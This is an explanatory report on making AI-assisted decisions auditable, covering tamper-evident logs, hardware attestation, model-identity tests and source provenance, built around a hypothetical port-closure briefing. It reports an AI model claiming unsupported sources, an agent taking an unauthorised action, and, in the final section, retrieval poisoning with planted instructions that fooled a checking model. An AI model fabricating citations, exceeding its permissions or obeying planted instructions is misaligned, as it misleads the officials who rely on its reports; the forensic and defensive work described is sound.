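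The report's suggestions create no new legal duty. Federal securities rules, however, require brokerage firms to keep their business communications, generally for three years, and regulators can demand to see them. These rules clearly cover an AI-written email to a client. It is less clear whether they cover a prompt that an employee types and never sends to another person, so a firm that follows only the binding rules may keep the AI's advice without the prompt that produced it.

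American intelligence agencies were recording sources long before language models. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analytic reports to cite their sources and describe factors that affect the sources' quality and credibility. Directive 203, from the same year, requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. Under these standards, the port briefing would need more than a list of 12 documents. It would have to include a warning to the minister if the most alarming document came from a second-hand source, and identify any step between the evidence and the 70% that rested on an assumption.

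PROV and the newer logging formats don't do this by themselves. The directives cover the analyst's reasoning but not the reader's decision. An official could ignore a perfectly sourced assessment and leave no explanation without anyone breaking either directive.

Likewise, none of the AI rules compared below requires the person in charge to explain why they accepted or rejected what the AI produced. Only FINRA suggests recording prompts and model versions. This is probably because the police and court rules treat AI as a writing or research aid, so they focus on accuracy and call for signatures and checks.

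| Rule | Model version | Prompts | Sources | Drafts | Human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 524 | Program name only | No | Footage used | First AI draft | No, only a signature that the facts are true |
| Kerala court policy | Tool name only | No | No | No | No, only how someone verified the output |
| FINRA's 2026 report (suggestions) | Yes | Yes | No | AI outputs | No |
| Intelligence directives 203 and 206 (not specific to AI) | No | No | Yes, with their quality | No | The analyst's reasoning, but not the decision-maker's |

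## Making a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Under most of the rules above, the organisation that may have to answer for a decision also keeps the record of it. Anyone who controls a log can usually rewrite it, so readers have to trust the organisation's word that nobody has. The clearest example of what can go wrong is an accounting system that did not involve AI.

### The Post Office's word

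In 2000 Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, across its branches. If a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for dishonesty. Around 1,000 people faced wrongful prosecution, as Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*, and compensation had passed £1.7 billion by the end of September 2026.

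In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants. Those 39 prosecutions had depended on Horizon's figures, with no independent evidence that any money was missing. The Post Office knew Horizon had serious problems, but it insisted the system was reliable and did not disclose the problems to defendants. The judges concluded that it had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof, leaving subpostmasters to show that a loss shown by Horizon had never happened. Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found that Post Office bosses "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

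The parties also disputed who could change the data. The High Court's main ruling on the software, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), describes the evidence of Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon at Fujitsu. Roll said he had inserted transactions into branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses replied in writing that this was impossible, and the Post Office's expert agreed, but before the trial they conceded that Roll was right.

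Horizon could also lose entries by accident. When an engineer replaced a branch's counter terminal, the new one sometimes started work before it had copied all the old messages. It then gave new messages the same numbers as the ones it had not yet copied, which blocked the missing messages from arriving later. In November 2001, one branch lost three messages this way, and its accounts were out by £3.27.

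A tamper-evident log is one that lets readers detect later alterations or deletions, though it can't prevent them. Such a log would have exposed the lost messages. It could also have exposed Fujitsu's insertions if each branch had signed its own entries with a key that Fujitsu did not hold. (A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but that anyone can check.)

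### Chaining the entries together

The basic design is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash computed from the entry itself and from the hash before it:

```
h(n) = H(h(n-1), entry n)
```

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. If the twelve rows of the port file are entries 1 to 12, the final hash, h(12), is 32 bytes long but depends on every character in the file.

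Suppose an official later wants it to look as if the minister had suspected contamination all along. He changes her first estimate, which is entry 10, from 30% to 55%. Anyone who recomputes the chain will then find three mismatches:

```
entry 10  first estimate  30% -> 55%  h(10) differs from the stored value
entry 11  version read    unchanged   h(11) differs, because h(10) goes into it
entry 12  decision        unchanged   h(12) differs, because h(11) goes into it
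```

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that nobody can get around this without breaking the hash function. If two different logs of the same length end in the same hash, a checker working backward from the end must reach a step where the inputs to H differ but the outputs match. Whoever made the logs would therefore have found two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

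Deleting or inserting an entry also causes a mismatch. Nakrani points out that insertion is the subtlest case, because a forger can give the new entry the correct previous hash. But the genuine entry that follows still contains the hash of the entry that used to precede it, so the chain breaks there.

However, the official can fix all three mismatches by recomputing h(10), h(11) and h(12) and storing the new values. He needs no secret to do this. Nakrani's software took about 39 microseconds per entry to record a log of 100,000 entries, so an insider could rebuild the whole log in about four seconds. His change is detectable only if somebody else has kept the original h(12).

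### Keys that the computer erases

Forward-secure keys make the rewriting harder. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee set out the idea for audit logs in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a computationally cheap method for machines that an attacker might capture. In a simple version, the log starts with a secret key, k(1), and an outside party such as the national archive keeps a copy. For each entry, the computer uses the current key to compute a tag, which is a short code that nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

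```
tag(n) = T(k(n), h(n))
k(n+1) = H(k(n))
```

An intruder who takes over the computer after entry 12 finds only k(13). Hashing works in one direction, so the intruder can't recover k(10) from k(13) to make a valid tag for the altered estimate. The archive can compute k(10) from k(1) and find that the tag is wrong. This check can't detect false entries added after the break-in, because the intruder can use k(13) to give them valid tags.

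This works against an intruder, or an official who regrets an entry a year later, but not against an owner who planned to cheat from the start and kept a copy of k(1). After Horizon, it would be unreasonable to assume that owners can always be trusted, so somebody outside has to hold a value that the owner can't take back.

### Proving one entry without handing over the log

The simplest thing to give an outsider is the latest hash in the chain. But if the ministry's log holds a million entries, an outsider with only that hash would need all the later entries to check an early one, and many of them would concern unrelated decisions. Even if the ministry hashed each entry first and sent only the hashes, they could come to 32 megabytes.

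A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, which is the root. For the first eight entries of the port file, up to the model's raw draft, the tree looks like this:

```
                  root
             /            \
          1-4              5-8
         /   \            /   \
      1-2     3-4      5-6     7-8
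      / \     / \      / \     / \
     1   2   3   4    5   6   7   8
```

Suppose the shipping company holds the root, and the ministry wants to prove that the raw draft, entry 8, was in the log. It can do this with an inclusion proof. The ministry sends the draft and three hashes: the one for entry 7, the one for 5–6 and the one for 1–4. The company hashes the draft and combines the result with the first hash to get the hash for 7–8, then combines that with the second to get the hash for 5–8, and that with the third to get a root. If this matches the root it already holds, the draft was in the log. The company never sees the system prompt or the retrieved documents.

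Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Proving that a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries contains a particular entry therefore takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains every entry of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. By 10:50 the port file has twelve entries. In the usual layout, its new root is the hash of the old root for entries 1–8 combined with a hash covering entries 9–12. The ministry sends the company that second hash, and the company combines it with the root it already had. If the result matches the new root, the first eight entries haven't changed. Proofs for other sizes can need a few more hashes but stay short.

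Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach with the efficient form of these proofs, which they published in 2009. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for wrongly issued website certificates, then put the same kind of tree into use across the internet. RFC 9162 specifies the system's second version. The mathematics has therefore been in practical use for much longer than any of the AI products that now rely on it.

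### Cutting, forking and leaving out

An owner can still cheat without altering any entry, for example by deleting the end of the log. If the ministry deleted entries 11 and 12, the port file would stop at the minister's 30% estimate, and every remaining hash would match. Sequence numbers expose a gap in the middle of a log, but not a missing end. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a test of deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain caught nine and missed the one at the end, because no later entry referred to the deleted entry.

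The remedy is for an outsider to keep a recent root and the number of entries it covers. Forward-secure keys also help a little. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 10 doesn't have the key for a new entry 11, so they can't convincingly continue the log.

An owner can also keep two versions of a log. The ministry could show an auditor one with the 30% estimate and a court another with 55%, and each would pass every internal check. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten such forks and found that neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree detected any of them. They detected all ten when they published the roots on a public blockchain.

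A ministry could probably use a witness instead of a blockchain. A witness is an outside body that signs each new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. The ministry couldn't get signatures on two conflicting versions of the log unless the witness colluded, and requiring several witnesses makes collusion harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler arrangements may be better where both sides agree in advance on whom to trust, but they didn't test any.

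Trusted timestamps are well worth having for a commit-first record because they guard against backdating. An outside service signs a hash of the record together with the current time, so the ministry couldn't invent a first estimate next week and date it 10:30 today.

All of these remedies depend on how often the ministry sends a root outside, because it can still rewrite any entry made since the last one. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a root every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap blockchain. At one entry per second, the ministry could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of entries. But a ministry that logs 30 entries a day would go more than three days between roots, so it would do better to publish one whenever the minister signs a decision.

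The hardest attack to stop is never writing the entry. Entries can also be lost by accident, because software often releases an answer before saving the log, and a crash in between loses the entry. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a prototype that can hold back its answer until the storage system confirms that the entry is saved. It then issues a signed receipt with a sequence number. If a write fails, the system stops rather than skip a number. In the port case, the adviser would get the draft only after the system had logged it, and she could later use her receipt to demand the matching entry.

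Receipts don't help if the adviser never uses the ministry's system. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't aim for completeness, because their recorder can't capture an action that bypasses it. Hardware that attests to which software is running could make bypassing harder, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot on her own phone.

### What the prototypes measured

Four systems from 2026 apply these methods to AI records. All the results below come from the authors' tests of their own prototypes. These tests measured different things on different machines, so the figures don't show which system is best.

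| System | Speed | Tamper tests | Weakness the authors admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | 22 microseconds per entry | Caught all 2,000 random edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions | Whoever controls the storage can rebuild the chain |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 48 microseconds per entry | Caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with roots published outside | Can't detect actions that bypass the recorder |
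| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | 142 microseconds per request, or 16 milliseconds if it waits for storage | Checks for gaps, corrupted records and forged signatures, with no overall detection rate | Whoever holds the signing key can show different logs to different readers |
| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | About 62 upload requests per second, in a test with 314 machines | Rejected all three kinds of tampering tried | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record |

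Waiting for storage would add only about half a second to a port file of 30 entries, but a company handling thousands of chatbot requests per second would struggle to wait for every one. Beshane's prototype handled about 27,000 requests per second without waiting for storage and only about 240 when it waited. Adding workers didn't help, because the prototype numbered entries one at a time.

Nakrani's perfect detection rates confirm only that the software works as intended, since detection, as Nakrani says, follows from the design. The trials also cover a forger who changes an entry and leaves the later hashes alone, whereas a competent insider would recompute them. All 500 deletions were detected, but Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a plain chain misses a deletion at the end, so presumably Nakrani never deleted the final entry.

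Structured entries also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and searched for the safety check involved. A keyword search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. But they wrote the searches knowing which failure they had planted, and real investigators rarely know so exactly what they are looking for.

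The best reason to wait for outside tests comes from Beshane, who rebuilt a system because its released prototype did not reproduce the performance reported in an earlier paper. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric's records so that a third party could check them with ordinary tools, but no independent person has yet tried.

### False entries survive too

A tamper-evident log reveals changes made to an entry after the software writes it, but not whether the entry was true when written. If someone altered an inspection report before the retrieval software found it, the port file would hold a correct hash of the altered report. The chain would match, the witness would sign the root, and an inclusion proof would show that the altered report was in the log. Nakrani's guarantee also depends on honest recording at the start.

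Many of Horizon's errors were of this kind. In late 2010, a branch returned 137 savings stamps worth £685 after the Post Office withdrew them from sale. A bug then put the £685 back into the branch's accounts twice, so Horizon showed £1,370 of stamps that the branch no longer had. Fraser found similar problems at other branches. A hash chain would have preserved both false entries, and a prosecutor could have truthfully told the jury that nobody had tampered with them.

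Valid signatures could make a bad record more persuasive. The Court of Appeal noted that each successful Post Office prosecution seemed to reinforce Horizon's reliability, and a page of valid signatures might impress a jury in the same way. The court upheld only three convictions, all in cases where the reliability of Horizon's data had not been essential. The port file likewise needs independent evidence, such as a laboratory test of the cargo, because its hashes can't show whether the 70% was right.

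## Proving which model and which sources were used

The model version listed in the port file could be false from the start, because the ministry's software records whatever name the supplier gives.

Providers' claims about which model they are serving are sometimes wrong. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5, whose services appear in 187 academic papers. Of 24 model offerings tested from three of the resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with the answers that known models give. One Gemini model scored about 84% on a medical benchmark through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A ministry would presumably avoid such resellers, but its contractor might not. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint match supports a model's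 identity but does not prove it.

### From a name to a signed hash

The weakest evidence for the entry is the supplier's own statement, such as the model field in Microsoft's Copilot logs. A dated model identifier, usually the product name plus a date, is a little better because it names a fixed release that an investigator can ask about. But the supplier still controls what runs under that identifier. For example, it might quantise the model, which means rounding the weights to save memory and money, and this can change the answers.

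A log can identify the model correctly without revealing a fault in the software running it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the software from choosing the most likely next words and went undetected for weeks. A log from those weeks could have named the right model throughout, even though some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

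Model signing, in which the developer signs a hash of the files that contain the weights, identifies the model more firmly. A ministry that runs an openly released model on its own servers can hash its copy and compare the result with the signed hash. If the supplier keeps the weights secret, an inspector could check them against the hash later, as with a secret system prompt.

But the signature doesn't connect those weights to the briefing. Kao's scheme partly addresses this by signing hashes of the inputs, outputs, configuration and computing environment together, so the supplier couldn't later claim that the record referred to another model. However, the supplier's own software fills in every field, so the supplier could have entered the wrong model's hash when the record was made.

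### Attestation, step by step

Hardware attestation replaces the supplier's assurance with a signature from the computer's processor. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the operating system and the machine's operator can't read or alter through software.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out a design for a funding agency that uses a model to score grant proposals before a human panel decides. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't write for the machine. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the approved versions. The design has six steps:

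1. The agency's software hashes the submitted file, strips out hidden text and metadata, and hashes the cleaned text. It logs both hashes and lists anything suspicious.
2. When the TEE starts, the processor computes a measurement, which is a combined hash of the model's weights, the rubric, the prompt template, the settings and the program that runs the model.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier compares the measurement with a list of approved hashes that the agency published in advance.
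4. The TEE checks the cleaned text against its hash, adds the prompt and rubric, runs the model, and hashes both the full input and the output.
5. The TEE signs a bundle of all this evidence, including a timestamp from an outside service.
6. The agency adds the bundle to a Merkle log.

In symbols, the main pieces are:

```
measurement  M = H(program, weights, rubric, prompt, settings)
attestation  A = Sign_chip(M, random number, time)
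bundle       B = Sign_TEE(hashes of file, cleaned text, full input
                          and output; M; A; timestamp; output)
```

The verifier supplies the random number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The TEE creates its signing key for that session only, and the attestation certifies the key. This ties the output to the start-up that the processor measured.

An auditor who holds the bundle can make five checks.

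| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation's signature leads back to the chip maker | A genuine chip's key signed the report | Whether somebody stole that key |
| The measurement matches the published list | The TEE loaded the approved model, rubric and prompt | Whether the approved versions are any good |
| The output matches its hash | Nobody changed the scores after the TEE signed them | Whether the panel read them |
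| The original file matches its hash | The agency logged the file that the applicant sent | Whether the cleaning removed something that mattered |
| The timestamp comes from a trusted service | The bundle existed before the dispute | Whether the agency ran the model more than once |

Contrary to Bicakci's interpretation, the file check alone does not show that the agency evaluated the file the applicant submitted, because software outside the TEE cleans the file and computes the first two hashes. The agency could log the right file and give the model a version with a paragraph missing. To catch this, an auditor has to repeat the cleaning and compare the result with the second hash.

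Bicakci stresses that none of the five checks shows that a score is fair or correct. The checks also wouldn't reveal discarded runs, because the one bundle the agency kept would be genuine. The published list is another weak point if the agency maintains it alone, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold it. The design has no prototype or measured running costs.

The port ministry could still gain a lot from it. If the measurement included the system prompt, the supplier could keep the text secret but couldn't replace version 14 with a more alarming one without being noticed.

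### Where attestation can fail

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so an attestation from the main processor covers only part of the machine. On current Nvidia hardware, a verifier checks reports from both processors, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. According to *PAL*M* (2026), the GPU's report covers the GPU's own firmware and configuration. It therefore doesn't identify the model, and the measurement of the weights has to come from the main processor's side. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for larger ones.

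Physical access is a much bigger problem. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on servers they could physically reach. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines in trusted status, and could use such keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection too. Someone with a stolen key can sign a false statement that a TEE loaded the approved model.

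Intel has acknowledged that the researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. The company updated its revocation lists, which identify the keys that verifiers should reject, but a verifier with an old copy would still accept the fakes. A ministry that archives an attestation should therefore record which version of the list it checked, and check again if a dispute arises.

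Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these enclaves are supposed to protect against.

For decision records, the objection is strongest when an organisation owns the server itself. If the ministry kept the machine in its basement, the people with physical access would work for the body whose honesty was in question. A large cloud company has less reason to forge evidence about a port, but the ministry would then have to trust that company as well as the chip maker. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the owner physically protects the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signature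 that ties the attestation to a known data centre, because the standard signature does not show where the machine is.

A genuine attestation can also be linked to the wrong connection. Sardar (2026) reports a vulnerability in every implementation of one method of linking attestation to an encrypted network connection. According to SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, an attacker could silently redirect a user from the genuine server to a compromised one. Bicakci's design is probably less exposed to forged results, because the TEE signs the output itself.

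All of this depends on the supplier's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that a customer cannot switch on a TEE or verify its attestation unless the provider allows it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows that a large company can offer attestation and publish its software images for inspection. Bicakci also cites a Microsoft service that publishes which model, software and system prompt versions it has approved. If a supplier offers nothing similar, the ministry has only the model name in a log.

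### Recomputing an answer that won't repeat

A third party could provide stronger evidence by rerunning the recorded model on the recorded input and comparing the answers. This check doesn't rely on the supplier's word or a chip maker's keys, but the answers often differ even when the record is accurate.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually makes a weighted random choice among them. Turning off the randomness doesn't guarantee the same answer to the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server changes the order depending on how many requests it is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that different token.

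Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, with its randomness turned off, gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs. So if a single rerun of the port request returned 65%, that would be poor evidence of tampering. Engineers can remove most of this variation if the hardware and software stay fixed, but suppliers often run a mix of different hardware and software.

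Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by checking the original answer instead of generating a new one. The supplier records the seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. The verifier then feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the model and, at each position, works out which token it would have chosen:

```
score(token) = logit(token) + T × noise(token)
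gap          = score(verifier's choice) - score(token in the answer)
```

The logit is the model's score for a token, T controls variety, and the seed determines the noise. The gap is zero when the briefing's token matches the verifier's choice. If the briefing has "likely" where the verifier would have chosen "probable", a gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, whereas a gap of 3 suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, capping the largest so that one unusual token can't dominate the average.

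In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the two smaller of the three models tested, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or very coarse rounding of the weights, so the two-page port briefing would be long enough. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, which might require several briefings. When the researchers pooled honest runs from different hardware for the third model, the method could no longer reliably detect a small change in the variety setting.

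The seed therefore belongs in the port file's settings entry. The adviser shouldn't choose it, because she could then try seeds until the model produced 70%.

A related family of methods compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations. These methods can expose coarse rounding within a few tokens, but they have a serious loophole: they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A supplier could write any text, run it through the right model, and submit calculations that match perfectly.

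These methods all require the model's weights, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that such a customer also lacks the seed and the full text the model received. A court-appointed inspector might obtain all three if the supplier kept the old version of the model.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for access, because it would let the supplier prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that it ran a particular model. Such proofs have been too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer, after about 23 days of preparatory computation. *FlashProve-Next* cites a newer system that takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the text, a delay that might be tolerable for a port closure. But that proof covers a version of the model with simpler arithmetic.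 On long answers the real model can diverge from this version, and then even an honest supplier can't produce a proof.

### What an outsider can test

An outsider who can only send questions to a service can still test it statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two services return the same distribution of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to both services several times, then counts how often two answers have the same character in the same position:

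```
distance = (matches within A) + (matches within B) - 2 × (matches between A and B)
```

If two answers from service A match in 12 places on average, two from service B match in 10, and one from each match in 8, the distance between the services is 12 + 10 − (2 × 8) = 6. For identical services, the distance should be about zero. To check whether chance could explain the 6, the tester randomly reassigns the answers to the two services many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the reassigned answers rarely produce a distance that large, the services probably differ.

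In simulations, Gao and colleagues set the test's false-alarm rate at 5%. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it caught a typical alteration, such as rounded weights, 77.4% of the time. If alterations are rare, many of the services it flags will be unaltered. For example, if ten of 100 services had altered their model, the test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag four or five.

Gao and colleagues then used a stricter 1% rate to test 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each test cost less than a dollar. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers. A flagged service hasn't necessarily cheated, since a rounding choice or a software bug would produce the same result. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested,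 whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

A supplier could make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest suppliers also vary in their configurations and hidden system prompts, so a test has to tolerate that variation without missing a swap. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems with a test that adjusts for shifts affecting a whole batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that remain very unlikely under the claimed model. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged any of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, it caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' method, caught no swaps in the settings where the company compared them under the same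 conditions.

The three settings in which API-TAIL did worse all involved the previous release of the same model, and in one of them it detected nothing. Gao and colleagues' test detected every swap between unrelated models but was weaker within the Llama family, at about 75%. This weakness matters for decision records because an investigator will often need to distinguish neighbouring versions of one product.

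These tests also measure how a service behaves over many answers, so they can't show which model wrote the port briefing at 09:05. The ministry could get better evidence by sending the service a standard set of prompts every month and saving the answers. Gao and colleagues' test can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones without access to the weights. If the June and July samples differed, an investigator would have a reason to question a supplier who said that nothing had changed.

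### Proving the sources

Bicakci's grant agency receives one file per applicant, but the port briefing draws on 12 documents that their owners may later edit or delete. The ministry therefore needs a snapshot of each document, with a hash and a timestamp, rather than just a link.

The decision record should include both the original file and the text that the software extracted for the model, for the same reason that Bicakci hashes a submission twice. A PDF can contain text that a human reader can't see, and extraction can lose a table that the reader relied on. With both versions, an investigator can tell whether the model failed to use the laboratory results or never received them.

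The twelve snapshots don't show what else the search could have found, so the record also needs the state of the index at 09:03: a hash of every document in it, and the version and settings of the ranking software. The port file can hold just a Merkle root of the hashes, as long as the ministry keeps the full list elsewhere. An investigator could then check whether last week's inspection was in the index. To rerun the search, the investigator would also need the documents themselves, which take a lot of storage if the index is large and changes daily. Keeping the old version of each document that changes would take less storage than copying everything each day.

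A snapshot shows what the ministry received but not who produced it. Signed content credentials can help establish that. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. The history can record who issued the file, which tools they used and what they edited, and it includes a hash of the content. If the port inspectorate signed its reports this way, the ministry could detect whether someone had changed a report before it reached the index.

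A valid signature shows where content came from, but not whether it is accurate. A forger could obtain a certificate for an official-sounding company, so the ministry would also have to check the signer's identity and decide in advance whose signatures it accepts.

Missing credentials are harder to interpret, because many genuine documents never had any and scanning a report or converting it to another format can remove them. If the retrieval software rejected every unsigned document, it might discard the one handwritten inspection note that contradicted the briefing. It would be better to accept these documents and mark them as unsigned in both the file and the minister's briefing.

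## Using the record to find a tampered advisory pipeline

Suppose one of the 12 documents behind the port briefing is a forged inspection report that somebody planted in the ministry's index a week before the decision. Two weeks after the minister closes the port, laboratory tests find the cargo clean, and the shipping company demands an inquiry. The clean result is only weak evidence of foul play, since the minister's 60% estimate left a 40% chance that the cargo was clean. An investigator has to use the decision record to work out whether the briefing was an honest mistake.

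### From the log to the forged report

He starts with the log, because every later step relies on it. He recomputes the hash chain and compares the final hash with the copy that an outside witness holds. Nakrani's software checked 100,000 entries in 1.2 seconds, and it reports the entry where a chain breaks. If everything matches, nobody has changed the entries since the witness signed.

Next the investigator asks each document's supposed issuer for the original and compares hashes. Eleven match, but the port inspectorate has no record of the twelfth. If the attacker had altered a genuine report instead, the hashes would differ and he could read the two versions side by side. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as the inspectorate correcting a typing error after the ministry took its snapshot.

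The briefing's citations can help only if the file records which document each one refers to. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, asked two language models to reconstruct 64 actions by AI agents from the logs of a simulated bank. The agents cited their sources with labels such as "in-3". In 28 cases, a reader needed a table linking labels to records to identify the source, and the researchers withheld it. One model, Sonnet, still claimed a source in 26 of those cases and was right in 22. This habit is harder to catch when the guesses are correct, because they look the same as supported findings. The port file therefore needs a line stating that "source 3" is the inspection report.

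The investigator now has a forgery, but he doesn't yet know whether it made any difference to the 70%.

### Rerunning the briefing without it

A counterfactual rerun repeats the recorded request with one thing changed. Here, the investigator removes only the forged report. Because answers vary from run to run, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) compares distributions of outcomes and reports confidence intervals. Shah has validated the method only on synthetic cases in which he planted the cause.

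The investigator also has to rerun the request with the forgery left in. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) call this control a placebo. They test proposed fixes for failed agent runs by restoring the run to an earlier point, making the fix, and letting the agent continue five times. From the success rate of these runs, they subtract the success rate of five runs that keep the agent's original action. Without this subtraction, the fix would be credited with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

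Suppose the port reruns come out like this:

| Version of the request | Runs estimating 60% or more | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 documents | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| Forged report removed | 4 of 20 | 8% to 42% |

The forged report very probably raised the estimate. With only five runs of each, the same proportions (four of five and one of five) would give intervals of 38% to 96% and 4% to 62%, which overlap too much to show whether the report had an effect. Yun and colleagues had even fewer runs in their one case suitable for a removal test, in which an agent had taken an unauthorised action. The action didn't recur in two runs with the suspect text or in two without it, so they learned nothing about the text's effect.

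Nothing else can change between the two sets of runs. Live search has to be off, or the model will receive today's documents. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how search assistants assign citations, describes a good safeguard. Before each of 452 trials, software compared the altered transcript with the original and would have stopped the trial if any undeclared field had changed.

The investigator must also decide whether to fill the empty twelfth place. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten search results and gives the model the other nine, which shows what the model would have written from the remaining documents. To find out what would have happened if the forgery had never entered the index, he should move the thirteenth-ranked document up. He can do this only if the record lists the 28 documents that the search passed over.

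### When several documents are forged

Removing one document at a time works poorly if the attacker planted several that make the same claim, because the remaining ones still mislead the model. *TracLLM* (2025) reports tests with five planted passages or instructions per question. When the researchers removed one text at a time and flagged those whose removal mattered most, only 17% to 34% of the flagged texts were planted. Their own method tests groups of texts, keeps the most influential groups, splits them in half and repeats. Of the texts it flagged, 78% to 98% were planted.

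Giving the model each text alone and checking which ones produced the wrong answer was almost as accurate. This method was right 75% to 98% of the time and took seconds rather than minutes. It can miss texts that mislead only in combination, such as one that makes a false claim and another that tells the model to rely on it. But the port briefing has only 12 documents, so the investigator can use both approaches. Testing each document alone 20 times takes 240 runs, and removing every possible pair 20 times takes 1,320.

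Asking the model which source it used is a poor substitute. In the same tests, the model's answers were correct 61% to 74% of the time for planted misinformation but only 21% to 25% of the time for hidden instructions.

Reported success rates are higher for specialised tracing tools. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, which uses a language model to judge whether each retrieved text promotes the wrong answer. It removes the texts that do, replaces them with the next-ranked ones, and repeats the check until enough texts pass. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly across three kinds of attack.

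RAGForensics performed worse against other attacks. Many of the same researchers later built a second tool, RAGOrigin, and retested the first. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RAGForensics missed 79% and 87% of the planted texts when one newer attack targeted two collections of questions. The planted texts contained instructions that misled the model doing the checking. RAGOrigin instead scores each text on how closely it matches the question and how much it raises the probability of the wrong answer. On the same two collections, it classified 97% to 100% of texts correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean ones.

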